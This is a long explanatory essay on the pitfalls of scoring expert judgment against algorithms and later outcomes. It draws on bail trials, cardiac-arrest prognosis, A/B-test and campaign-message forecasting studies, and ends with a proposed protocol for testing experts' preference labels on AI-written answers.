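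A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced a worse result for a different algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment. It uses a person's age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge saw its recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim data from the trial on 1,891 first arrests in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

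Random assignment lets researchers compare the judge's decisions with and without the recommendation despite the missing outcomes. Both groups of cases should contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime if released without a deposit. Each of these people gets either a correct release, which researchers can observe, or needless cash bail, which they can't. So if seeing the recommendation raises correct releases by 25 per 1,000 cases, researchers can infer that it lowers needless bail by 25 per 1,000, even without knowing how many needless bail decisions there were in either group.

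The algorithm's recommendations made no clear difference to the judge's accuracy. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated its best and worst possible results. As D'Amour explains, the uncertainty comes from people whom the algorithm would have released but the judge did not. This group was small because the algorithm was usually harsher when the two disagreed. The algorithm alone would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge, with no clear difference in how many released people committed new crimes. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was also too harsh.

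Whether a judge or an algorithm scores better can depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge clearly better than the algorithm if one needless bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that leads to a new crime. Below that ratio, they couldn't tell from the data which was better.

The two bail studies are compatible because they tested different things. In New York, researchers compared the algorithm with judges at the same release rate, which tests how well each ranks defendants. In Wisconsin, researchers compared the judge's decisions with recommendations that used a stricter cut-off. A more lenient cut-off might have removed much of the needless bail without changing how the algorithm ranked anyone. The New York algorithm also had the advantage of learning from several hundred thousand local cases.

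The best remedy for selective labels is to decide some cases at random. A lender can approve a small random sample of the loans it would normally refuse and see who repays. A court can hardly release dangerous defendants at random, so researchers have to rely on differences between judges or calculate best-case and worst-case results.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Doctors may withdraw life support from a comatose patient because they expect no recovery. The patient then dies, which seems to confirm the prognosis. Suppose doctors expect 100 patients to die, but ten would recover if kept on life support. The doctors withdraw it from 80 patients, including eight of those ten. Only the other two recover, so the prognosis looks 98% accurate when it was 90% accurate.

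Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 people who were comatose after their hearts had stopped. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or died from organ failure or another cardiac arrest when doctors may have been withholding some treatments. Small groups drawn from a panel of 38 experts reviewed each death and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

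In 64% of these cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, which is a low threshold. All the experts who reviewed the case put it at 1% or more in only 16% of cases, and at least one put it at 10% or more in 14%. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than outsiders. Nobody can check who was right, and all the experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic.

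Treatment decisions can also make statistical scores look more accurate than they are. *External validation of the PROLOGUE score to predict neurological outcome* (Blatter, Gökduman and colleagues, 2023) tested a score that predicts poor recovery after cardiac arrest from facts such as age and whether the pupils react to light. The score had an AUC of 0.83 in 687 patients, with death counted as a poor outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment partly because a patient's pupils don't react, the resulting deaths will make both the doctors and the score look more accurate.

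Withdrawing treatment can also hide excessive pessimism. If some of the ventilated patients in Boeck and colleagues' study died because the staff expected them to die and withdrew treatment, the staff's predictions were too pessimistic by more than the measured 20 points.

The best remedy is to keep the forecast from the people who decide on treatment. A 2025 trial protocol, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, takes a step towards this. Before staff may withdraw treatment solely because they expect a poor recovery, a specialist must assess the patient at least 72 hours into the trial. The specialist gives a prognosis but does not recommend whether to withdraw treatment.

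Researchers can also study only patients whose treatment continued. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 German patients who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had recovered well. Tests of eye reflexes in the first week had wrongly indicated a poor outcome for 5 of the 29 tested patients who later did well. By the end of the second week, the tests were wrong about only 1 of 33.

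No patient with two or more bad signs within 14 days recovered well. But only 33 patients in the study recovered well, so a test with a true false-alarm rate of 9% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing no false alarms. The doctors also saw the test results and may have treated some patients less intensively because of them. Goetze and colleagues left out 39 patients whose treatment stopped early, which could make the remaining group unrepresentative, although they found that these patients had test results like those of patients who did badly.

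A good warning can score badly because it leads people to prevent the harm it predicts. Suppose a nurse gives each of 100 babies a 60% chance of serious infection, which is exactly their risk without treatment. Doctors treat all of them, and only 20 fall ill. The nurse gets a Brier score of 0.32, while a colleague who said 20% for each baby would get a better score, 0.16, despite badly underestimating the risk without treatment.

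A rule fitted to past outcomes can be misleading when judges' decisions changed those outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an argument by Shawn Bushway and Jeffrey Smith about young offenders. If judges send all of them to a programme that greatly reduces their risk, past data may show little or no link between youth and crime. A rule fitted to those data would classify young offenders as safe, and a court that relied on it might stop sending them to the programme.

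Treatment can change the outcome being forecast. To reduce this problem, forecasters can give one probability for the outcome with treatment and another for the outcome without it. Researchers then score the forecast that matches what the doctors did. The other forecast remains untested unless patients are randomly assigned to treatment.

### Outcomes that depend partly on luck

Sometimes the better choice works out worse. A doctor may correctly pick the better of two treatments for a patient who then catches flu and feels terrible when the researcher calls. Suppose that luck and recording errors make a share *e* of outcomes point the wrong way, whatever the judge said. A judge who picks the truly better option with accuracy *a* will have a measured accuracy of

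$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

The first term is the share of picks that are correct and that the outcome confirms, and the second is the share that are wrong but that the outcome still confirms. If *a* is 0.75 and *e* is 0.2, the sum is 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65, so a judge who is right 75% of the time scores only 65%, and a perfect judge would score 80%.

This kind of noise pulls every score towards 50% but doesn't change their order. A rule with a true accuracy of 70% would score 62%, and the judge's lead over it would shrink from 5 percentage points to 3. A researcher would need about three times as many cases to detect the smaller lead, and with too few, a real difference can easily look like a tie.

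If researchers know *e*, they can calculate the true accuracy, which here is (0.65 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.75. They seldom know *e*, so the best remedy is to measure the outcome more carefully, for instance by asking about pain on several days instead of one. Adding cases makes it easier to detect a difference, but it doesn't raise the judge's expected score.

Noise in the recorded outcome can favour the rule over an expert who gives probabilities. Suppose an expert is correctly 95% sure which option is better. With *e* at 0.2, the recorded outcome will agree with the expert only 77% of the time (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2), so the expert will look overconfident. A rule fitted to past recorded outcomes will give 77%. Researchers can make the comparison fairer by using earlier cases to adjust the expert's probabilities in the same way.

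### Outcomes that measure only part of the job

A judge may accept a higher risk of a missed court date to keep a parent at home, or jail someone who seems violent but is likely to return to court. If researchers count only missed court dates, the judge will look worse than an algorithm that ignores everything else. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. They chose to study bail partly because the law limits what judges should consider when setting it. They think it would be foolish to draw the same conclusions about sentencing, where judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse.

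Even in bail decisions, judges might care about more than whether defendants come back to court. The researchers tested several such possibilities, including that judges accept more missed court dates to prevent violence. But at the judges' release rate, the algorithm trained only on missed court dates would also have reduced rearrests by 11.1%, and rearrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. An algorithm trained to predict those three crimes would have reduced rearrests for them by 57.3% and still done better than the judges on missed court dates.

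Another possibility is that judges were trying to limit racial disparities. Racial or ethnic minorities made up 88.9% of jailed defendants under the judges and 90.1% under the algorithm, which did not use race. The researchers then barred the algorithm from jailing more Black or more Hispanic defendants than the judges had, and it kept almost all its advantage in preventing missed court dates.

Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on defendants' jobs or families, so they turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received bail guidelines based on statistical predictions, and those judges moved their decisions towards the guidelines. The researchers reason that judges who were already balancing all their aims well would have ignored the guidelines. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because a judge might follow official guidelines to avoid blame.

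Rearrest is an imperfect measure of crime, because police don't catch everyone and they patrol some neighbourhoods more than others. A rule trained on arrests may partly reflect where the police patrol. That will raise its score for predicting arrests, even if it is no better at predicting crime.

The best remedy is to ask for the prediction separately from the decision. Before deciding on bail, a judge could write down an estimate of the defendant's chance of missing court. Researchers could then score that estimate for everyone released, whatever else the judge considered in the bail decision.

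### Graders who know how things turned out

Besides hindsight bias, graders can show outcome bias, judging a decision by its result even when they know the odds the decision-maker faced.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

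Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier answers, which probably made the effect smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 692 people, who each read only one version. On average, they rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even the 44 people who said outcomes shouldn't count gave higher ratings after successes.

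It isn't always wrong to consider the outcome, though. Baron and Hershey point out that a grader who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can treat a disaster as some evidence that there were warning signs. That justification is much weaker for a grader who has the full record.

The Brier score of a single forecast can mislead. A surgeon who correctly gives an 8% risk of death gets a penalty of about 0.006 if the patient lives and 0.85 if the patient dies, even though the forecast was equally good in both cases.

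Information can also leak from the judgment into the outcome, as probably happened in the 1941 study of electroshock therapy. The best remedy is to record the judgment first and hide it from whoever records the outcome. At most of the German hospitals in Goetze and colleagues' study, the people who assessed patients after a year had not seen the earlier test results. Similarly, anyone who grades the reasoning behind a decision should not know how the decision turned out.

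Rules, too, should use only facts recorded before the outcome. A rule that uses a later entry, such as a note about funeral arrangements, will look far more accurate than it could be in practice.

### Which side does each fault help?

| Fault | Favours the professional | Favours the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions hide outcomes | If researchers count only visible mistakes, because needless detentions stay hidden | If researchers guess the missing outcomes from recorded facts alone |
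| Predictions come true because people act on them | If staff act on the professional's forecast | If staff act on the rule, or on the same signs it uses |
| Warnings prevent the harm | If staff act on the rule's warnings | If staff act on the professional's warnings |
| Outcomes depend partly on luck | No | Only when scoring probabilities, if the rule was fitted to equally noisy outcomes |
| Outcomes measure only part of the job | Rarely | Usually, because the rule aims only at what researchers measure |
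| Judgments and outcomes leak into each other | Usually, if the professional knows the outcome or influences how others record it | If the rule uses facts recorded afterwards |

Random noise in yes-or-no calls only makes the comparison less clear, but the other faults can change who wins. A win is therefore more convincing when the likely fault favours the loser.

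## Can experts tell which of two options will turn out better?

When a judge jails a defendant, no one learns what that person would have done if released. A company comparing two web pages can avoid this problem by showing each page to half of its visitors, so it sees how both perform whichever one the experts preferred. Studies of this kind come closest to testing preference labels, because experts compare or rate the options and researchers then measure which one did better. Researchers have run them on ideas for AI research, web pages, campaign messages and attempts to change people's habits. In several, experts did no better than guessing.

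### Research ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked specialists which of two ideas for improving AI systems that work with language would do better. For example, they might have to pick which of two ways to trick a chatbot into breaking its safety rules works more often. The pairs came from published papers that reported results for both ideas on at least three standard tests, and the better idea was the one that won on more of them.

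The 25 specialists worked in five groups of five, each judging one topic, and 68% of them had published on their topic. They read descriptions of the two ideas without the results and spent about nine minutes on each pair. By majority vote, they were right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%. With so few pairs, their true accuracy could plausibly be between about 35% and 63%.

The best specialist on each topic did better, and together these five got 60% right. But Wen and colleagues picked them by their scores on the same pairs. If five people guess independently on nine pairs, the highest scorer will get about 69% right on average, so 60% isn't evidence of skill.

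Individual specialists matched their group's majority 75.1% of the time. Each person's own vote helps form the majority, so even five people tossing coins would each match theirs 69% of the time. The 75.1% figure implies that any two specialists agreed on roughly 55% to 63% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They probably still shared some mistakes. On pairs that Wen and colleagues had chosen because the more mathematical idea failed, its complexity often misled the specialists.

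A useful baseline would be a rule that always picks the newer idea. Researchers seldom publish a new method that performs worse than the old ones, so this rule could be hard to beat.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry out research ideas that expert reviewers had rated in an earlier study. The ideas were new ways of instructing language models, some proposed by researchers and some by an AI system. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and gave each one a randomly chosen idea on a topic that researcher had picked, without saying whether a person or the AI had written it. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and then wrote a short paper. Another round of expert reviewers scored the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

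Because of the random assignment, an idea's early rating didn't affect its chance of being tried, so the study avoided the selective labels problem. The scores run from 1 to 10, and the correlations are between an idea's early and late scores:

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Correlation | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | −0.02 | 4.9 | 4.9 | −0.08 |
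| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | −0.32 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 0.17 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.02 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | −0.09 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.16 |

The early reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, but after the experiments the human ideas had the higher average. The AI ideas' scores fell by more than chance would easily explain. It is less certain that the human ideas were better, because a gap of 0.7 across 43 ideas could be luck. The gap is statistically significant only if each of the 181 reviews is treated as separate evidence, which counts every project four or five times.

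The early reviewers were less accurate about the human ideas than the steady average of 4.8 suggests. The correlation was 0.02, so the ideas they had rated highest for effectiveness did hardly any better than the ones they had rated lowest.

None of the eight correlations is clearly different from zero. A clear difference would require a correlation beyond about ±0.40 for the 24 AI ideas and ±0.46 for the 19 human ones. Differences between reviewers also weaken the correlations. If half of the variation in both the early and late scores came from which reviewers happened to read the idea, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as 0.2. So the early reviewers may have had some foresight that a study of this size couldn't detect.

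The late scores are also expert opinions, so they are a weaker standard than the test results that Wen and colleagues used. This matters least for effectiveness, because the late reviewers could see the experimental results and had to judge whether the method beat the established alternatives. It matters more for excitement, which is just as much a matter of taste after the experiment.

The reviewers' comments suggest that many early scores were not really forecasts, because some reviewers assumed the method would work and rated how interesting it would be if it did. One called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and said the paper would deserve acceptance if the experiments succeeded. The late reviewers considered the actual results, and noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that the early reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. This explains why scores could fall,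 but not why they fell so much further for the AI ideas. The AI system may have been better at making ideas sound promising than at finding ones that worked.

Changes that the researchers made during the projects explain little of the fall in scores. In six AI projects, they replaced a planned evaluation by people with a cheaper automatic one. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

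### Web pages

Companies compare web pages with A/B tests, which randomly show visitors either the old or the new version and count how many buy something or sign up. Dooskin, whose AI model failed to predict the winners of fresh tests, also asked people to predict them. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells such predictions, so a poor result for human experts suits its business, but the company has also published its own model's failures.

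Fifteen professionals with at least two years' experience running A/B tests looked at screenshots of 50 pairs of pages and picked the winners. The old and new versions had each won 25 of the tests, so a preference for new pages couldn't raise anyone's score. Dooskin excluded people who had studied the library that the tests came from and dropped answers where an expert recognised the test.

The 15 experts were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 pairs. Their true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 58%, but not much higher.

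Yet the experts agreed with one another much more than the specialists in Wen and colleagues' study did. Kappa between pairs of experts averaged 0.53, which corresponds to about 77% agreement when both answers are equally common. The experts evidently noticed similar things in the pages and drew similar conclusions, but those conclusions had no visible connection with what customers did.

In a contest that Dooskin cites, more than 200 practitioners predicted the results of eight real A/B tests, with a prize for anyone who got six right. Nobody won, and they averaged 2.3 correct predictions, or 29%. That is close to what guessing would produce if each question had three possible answers, such as better, worse and no different.

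### How many independent opinions do 15 experts provide?

Pooling opinions works when people make different mistakes, because shared mistakes don't cancel out. If 15 experts are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote will be right about 79% of the time.

The effective number of experts measures this overlap. Write σ² for the variance of one expert's vote and ρ for the correlation between two experts' votes on the same pair. The average of *n* votes then has the variance

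$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

The first term on the left comes from each expert's own variation, and the second from what each pair of experts has in common. The average of *n*<sub>eff</sub> unrelated votes would have the variance σ²/*n*<sub>eff</sub>. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{15}{1 + 14 \times 0.54} \approx 1.8$$

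where 0.54 is Dooskin's estimate of ρ. Fifteen experts were therefore worth about two independent ones. Recruiting hundreds more of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number can't rise above 1/ρ, which is 1.85.

A low effective number is a bad sign when accuracy is near 50%, as it was here, because the experts must then share their mistakes as well as their correct answers. It isn't a bad sign in itself, since fifteen experts who were always right would also always agree, and the formula would count them as one.

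Dooskin blames wrong predictions on folk wisdom about what makes a good web page, which experts learn from one another and AI models learn from what experts write. Two AI models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74, but each had a kappa of only about 0.2 with the winners. For one pair of pages, all 36 votes from the AI judges went to an interactive introduction over a plain sign-up page, but the sign-up page won.

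The recorded outcomes may also reflect common beliefs about good design. When Dooskin recalculated the statistics for 336 tests in the library, 44% of the recorded winners came from tests without a statistically significant result. In such a test, the leading version may have been ahead by luck. Dooskin suspects that the library's editors followed the common beliefs in these cases, so a judge who shares those beliefs gets credit for agreeing with the editors. The evidence for this is weak, because the AI model's kappa was 0.14 over all the tests and 0.11 over the significant ones, a gap that could easily be chance. Doubtful winners can't explain the human experts' score, because all 50 tests they judged had significant results.

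### Messages and policies

Political campaigns pay consultants for advice on what to say to voters. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, collected 172 messages on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. The messages came from sources such as voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. The researchers then surveyed 23,167 people, showed messages to a randomly chosen group of them, and compared that group's opinions with those of people who had seen none.

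Next, 1,524 political professionals and 21,247 members of the public predicted how well the messages would work. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91% of the professionals said they were directly involved in developing messages. Both groups did barely better than chance. Neither long experience nor expertise in the issue improved accuracy.

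The public, unlike the professionals, expected messages to change more minds than they do. Once Broockman and colleagues allowed for this, the professionals had no meaningful advantage. They had a better idea of how small the effects of messages usually are, but not of which messages had larger effects, which is what a campaign needs to know when choosing between two slogans.

The measured effects were uncertain. The survey produced 67,215 responses, or fewer than 400 per message, which isn't many for detecting a small shift in opinion. Some messages probably looked more persuasive than others only because of sampling noise, which moves everyone's accuracy closer to chance.

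Campaigns and health agencies often ask audience members how persuasive a message seems. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes, after correcting for imprecise measurement. *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) argues that correlations like this one, calculated across people, can't show that the highest-rated messages work best.

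Suppose message A gets an average persuasiveness rating of 6 and leaves its audience with an average attitude of 4 towards the cause, while message B gets a rating of 5 and leaves its audience at 5. Within each audience, people who already like the cause rate the message higher, and each extra point of rating goes with an extra point of attitude. If the ratings in each audience are spread evenly from two points below its average to two points above, the correlation between rating and attitude across everyone is 0.78, even though the message with the higher average rating is the worse one. A test of whether ratings can choose between messages therefore has to compare messages, as Broockman and colleagues did.

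Campaigns increasingly run experiments instead of relying on judgment. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 such experiments from the 2018 and 2020 US elections, covering 617 advertisements. They had the complete archive of one testing platform, including any disappointing results. An archive like that would be useful for scoring consultants' predictions.

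In a megastudy of gym visits, impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would work best (*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, 2021). A megastudy is a very large field experiment that tests many treatments at the same time, on one large sample, with the same objectively measured outcome (Duckworth and Milkman, *A guide to megastudies*, 2022). In the gym study, 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. The most successful one gave people tiny rewards for coming back after a missed workout.

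Experts did better than the public in some other studies. *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions* (Chu, Voelkel and colleagues, 2024) compared 14,076 forecasts with the results of an experiment on 32,059 people. The forecasts were about ways to reduce Americans' partisan hostility and their support for undemocratic practices and political violence. Academics and people who work on the problem directly were both more accurate than the public.

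Academics correctly ruled out more of the interventions that didn't work, while practitioners correctly identified more of those that did. Practitioners may simply have been more willing to say that something would work. But they were also better at predicting the most successful interventions, and academics were better at predicting the least successful, so the two groups may have had different knowledge as well. If so, an organisation with money for one programme would want the practitioners' advice, and one deciding what to cut would want the academics'.

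Beating the public is easy, as the poor scores of Tetlock's undergraduates showed. It is harder to beat the simple rule of predicting that nothing will work. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a 63-country study of climate messages, describes a linked forecasting experiment with US participants. Academics predicted effects on beliefs and on support for policies better than the public did. But when the researchers compared the forecasts with rules such as "no effect", no group could accurately predict how the messages would change behaviour, measured as effort towards planting trees. *Politicizing mask-wearing* had 1,034 people forecast the effects of seven messages about masks. Academics and practitioners were again more accurate than the public, and the forecasts correlated with the results, but every group overestimated the messages' effects.

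So part of the experts' advantage may come from knowing that most interventions do little. Someone can know that without being able to tell which of two interventions is better.

Experts on teaching had more success with individual cases. *Edustories* (Štefánik, Nehyba and colleagues, 2026) gave five of them 310 descriptions of how trainee teachers in Czech schools handled difficult behaviour. The experts rated how appropriate each response was, and the researchers converted the ratings into predictions of failure, short-term success or long-term success. The experts were right 57% to 64% of the time. Always predicting long-term success, the most common outcome, would have been right about 45% of the time in the full collection. The experts also agreed closely with one another (kappa 0.74).

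The conversion may have lowered the experts' accuracy, because only the lowest possible rating counted as a prediction of failure, and most of their mistakes were failures they had predicted would be short-term successes. Other features of the study probably helped them. The trainee teachers reported the outcomes themselves and wrote the descriptions after they knew the results, so those who were pleased with the result may have described the response more favourably. An expert could predict the outcome from that tone without knowing anything about what works.

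### When does an expert's confidence mean something?

Even an expert who is usually wrong can be useful if they know when they are likely to be right. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked experts to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The questions came from 405 tasks in 33 specialised fields, and each expert answered questions in their own. About 40% of the tasks were multiple-choice, and the rest asked for a number or an explanation in the expert's own words. The experts' accuracy was about 20% overall, and chemists did worst, at 9%.

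The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated impossible to predict, and about 80% of the time on those they rated very predictable. Since they were right only 20% of the time overall, they can have given the top rating to at most about a fifth of their answers. A laboratory could still save a good deal of money by skipping the unpromising experiments in that group.

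The web experts' confidence did not predict their accuracy. They were right on 49.3% of the calls they felt most sure about, compared with 48.5% of all their calls.

The question format explains part of this contrast. Someone who guesses at a number will nearly always be wrong, so accuracy can range from almost nothing on some questions to 80% on others and still average 20%. On a choice between two options, a guess is right half the time. If the web experts had been right on 80% of their surest fifth and had guessed the rest, they would have scored 56% overall. An expert who scores close to 50% overall can't have made many reliable calls unless their other calls were worse than guesses.

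The question format may also have made the scientists' judgment look better than it was. Multiple-choice questions were much easier for the AI models that Sehwag and colleagues tested, and the experts may have rated those questions as more predictable simply because the right answer was among the options. The models were also more accurate on the questions that the experts had rated as predictable, so the ratings do reflect a real difference between questions, but it is hard to say how much of that difference comes from the science and how much from the format.

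But the most important difference is probably how predictable the subjects are. Some experiments follow from well-established principles, which a chemist or physicist can recognise. Web pages may have no such principles. Dooskin tried to predict the winners of 279 tests from the type of change alone, using how often that type had won in other tests, and got a kappa of 0.015. If a change that helps one site is about as likely to hurt the next, someone can run A/B tests for years, with fast and accurate feedback, and learn nothing that applies to new tests. Kahneman and Klein's first condition for skilled intuition, an environment with reliable clues, would then not be met, even though the second would be.

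The web experts presumably felt confident when a page fitted their profession's beliefs about good design. Agreement among colleagues would have made them more confident, though in this case it should not have.

### Are the contests too close?

Researchers and companies test options that someone already considers promising, so the experts in these studies seldom got an easy pair, such as a sales page with a "buy" button and one without. Caplan similarly complained that Tetlock asked few easy questions.

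The effect of close contests on accuracy can be very large. Suppose an expert's estimate of the difference between two options is unbiased, with errors that follow a bell curve. If the true difference is *d* and the standard deviation of the errors is *s*, the chance of picking the better option is Φ(*d*/*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

| True difference divided by the expert's typical error | Chance of picking the better option |
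|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 98% |

The same expert could therefore appear to have no skill in one study and great skill in another. An expert who reliably rejects bad options before the test also gets no credit for it, because those options never appear in the data.

The 45 pairs seem to have been harder than usual. Wen and colleagues call them a challenging subset, and a model they had trained on earlier results was right on 64.4% of them, compared with 77% of all 1,585 test pairs. Luck could explain some of that drop, since the subset is so small. The model's score also suggests that the descriptions contained usable clues that the specialists missed.

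In the other studies, the closeness of the options is a weaker explanation for the experts' errors. In the gym megastudy, some programmes raised visits by a quarter while more than half had no clear effect, and the judges still couldn't pick out the best. *What's at stake in political messaging?* (2022), an MIT thesis based on large survey experiments, concludes that the effects of real campaign messages are very small on average but vary widely. The web experts' tests all had statistically significant winners, though on a busy site even a tiny difference can be significant.

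Counting every pair equally can also hide how useful an expert is. Suppose the better option brings one extra sale in each of eight pairs and ten extra sales in each of two others. An expert who guesses on the eight close pairs and gets four right, but also gets both lopsided pairs right, is only 60% accurate. Following that expert would still capture 24 of the 28 extra sales, compared with 14 on average from tossing a coin. None of the accuracy figures for ideas or web pages could reveal an expert like this.

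Sorting the pairs by how far apart the two outcomes were would help show whether an expert scored poorly because the options were close or because the expert lacks skill. An expert whose accuracy rises as the gap widens has skill that the close pairs hid. An expert who stays at 50% even when one option turned out far better has no skill at that kind of choice, and one who falls below 50% probably believes something false.

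## How could expert preference labels be tested against later outcomes?

A company could test its experts' labels by trying both options, as researchers did with web designers' picks. Nobody seems to have done this with human experts who compare AI answers, so the protocol below is a proposal, though researchers have tried most of its parts.

Suppose a clinic has an AI system write two versions of each appointment reminder, and a communications specialist labels the one they think is better. The clinic wants to know whether the versions the specialist prefers bring in more patients.

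### A protocol in six steps

1. Choose tasks whose results someone will be able to observe. The clinic can send each version to a random half of its patients and count how many turn up. The pairs should be a random sample of what the system normally writes, because experts may do better or worse on pairs that somebody picked for being interesting.
2. Fix the outcome and the date before anyone sees a result. Here the outcome could be the share of patients who attend, according to the booking system, among those who got a reminder in March. The plan should also cover ties and appointments that the clinic cancels.
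3. Ask for a label and a confidence. Each specialist picks a version and gives the chance, from 50% to 100%, that it will bring in more patients. A random half of the specialists could instead get the usual question, "Which is better?" Comparing the two groups would show whether ordinary preference labels already work as forecasts.
4. Name the rival rule. It could be to pick the longer message, pick the newer version, or follow a vote of non-experts. If researchers try many rules after seeing the results, one of them will probably win by luck.
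5. Hide the results from the raters, and the labels from everyone who could affect the results. A receptionist who knows which version the specialist preferred might phone those patients more often.
6. Score the expert and the rule on the same pairs, using accuracy for the choices and the Brier score for the probabilities.

Researchers should use a separate batch of pairs to decide which way a rival rule points, such as whether it prefers longer or shorter answers, so that they don't fit it to the pairs they test it on. Frick and colleagues tested a rule that always prefers the longer answer, using pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. It was right 46% of the time on average, and 31% of the time on one set of programming tasks. Unless many of those programs tied in length, a rule that prefers the shorter answer would have been right about 69% of the time and beaten 14 of the 15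 AI judges in the study.

Experts can also score badly because they are careless. Liu and colleagues suggest showing raters some pairs twice. If a specialist clicks at random on 20% of pairs and is consistent on the rest, the two labels will match on 90% of the repeated pairs. If the specialist's overall accuracy is 58%, their accuracy on the 80% they labeled carefully must be 60%, so carelessness explains very little of the poor score.

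### What have researchers already done?

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) carried out nearly the whole protocol, but with AI models in place of human experts. Six models read seven recent papers about language-processing AI and proposed small follow-up experiments, five at a time. For each experiment, the model set a threshold for the result and estimated the probability of passing it. It also ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were. A separate AI system then attempted all 415 experiments without access to the forecasts or rankings. Even the experiments ranked last got results, so the rankings didn't determine which outcomes were observed.

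The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a base rate taken from the other papers' experiments. But a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five short descriptions did about as well, so the first copy's extra reading and searching hadn't measurably improved its forecasts.

How good the rankings look depends on the baseline. Three AI auditors decided which experiment in each group of five had turned out most valuable, and the model's top-ranked experiment matched their choice 38% of the time. A random pick would match 20% of the time, so the models seem to have had some judgment. But picking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well. The ranking matched the auditors 3 percentage points more often, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −8 to 15 points. The auditors' verdicts are also weaker evidence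 than the thresholds, because they are opinions from AI models that had seen the results.

Fixing an outcome in advance proved difficult. Four of the proposals tested the same idea, and all the AI reviewers thought that all four results supported it. But only three passed. Those three had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points, and the fourth had set it at 8. A test of preference labels avoids this problem, since it only has to determine which of two options did better on the same measure.

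| Part of the protocol | Already done | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Try both options | Web pages, campaign messages and some research ideas | Ordinary AI answers that experts have labelled |
| Fix the outcome first | Kanke's thresholds, with AI forecasters | The same for human experts' labels |
| Record confidence | Web professionals said how sure they were | A probability with every preference label |
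| Name rival rules | Kanke's base rate and "written first" rule; the public's forecasts about campaign messages | Longer answer, newer option and non-expert vote, all on the same pairs |
| Hide results and labels | Kanke hid the rankings from the system that ran the experiments | The same for human experts and AI answers |

### Three ways to get the outcomes

Carrying out both options that an expert compared gives the clearest test, because every label then turns out right or wrong. *Ideation Arena* (2026), for example, contains more than 6,000 votes by 105 researchers who compared AI-written research proposals before anyone had carried them out. Someone could carry out a random sample of those pairs and score the votes against the results.

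Waiting takes fewer resources, but it usually reveals the result of only the option that somebody used. Waiting works best when a single event settles both options. For example, if one AI answer says that a bill will pass this year and the other says it won't, we will know which was right by the end of the year. The choice of outcome also matters. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether AI systems can anticipate the papers that researchers publish after a cut-off date. It explicitly treats those papers as a record of what the research community chose to do, not as a measure of scientific merit. A judge could therefore do very well on that test by spotting research fashions.

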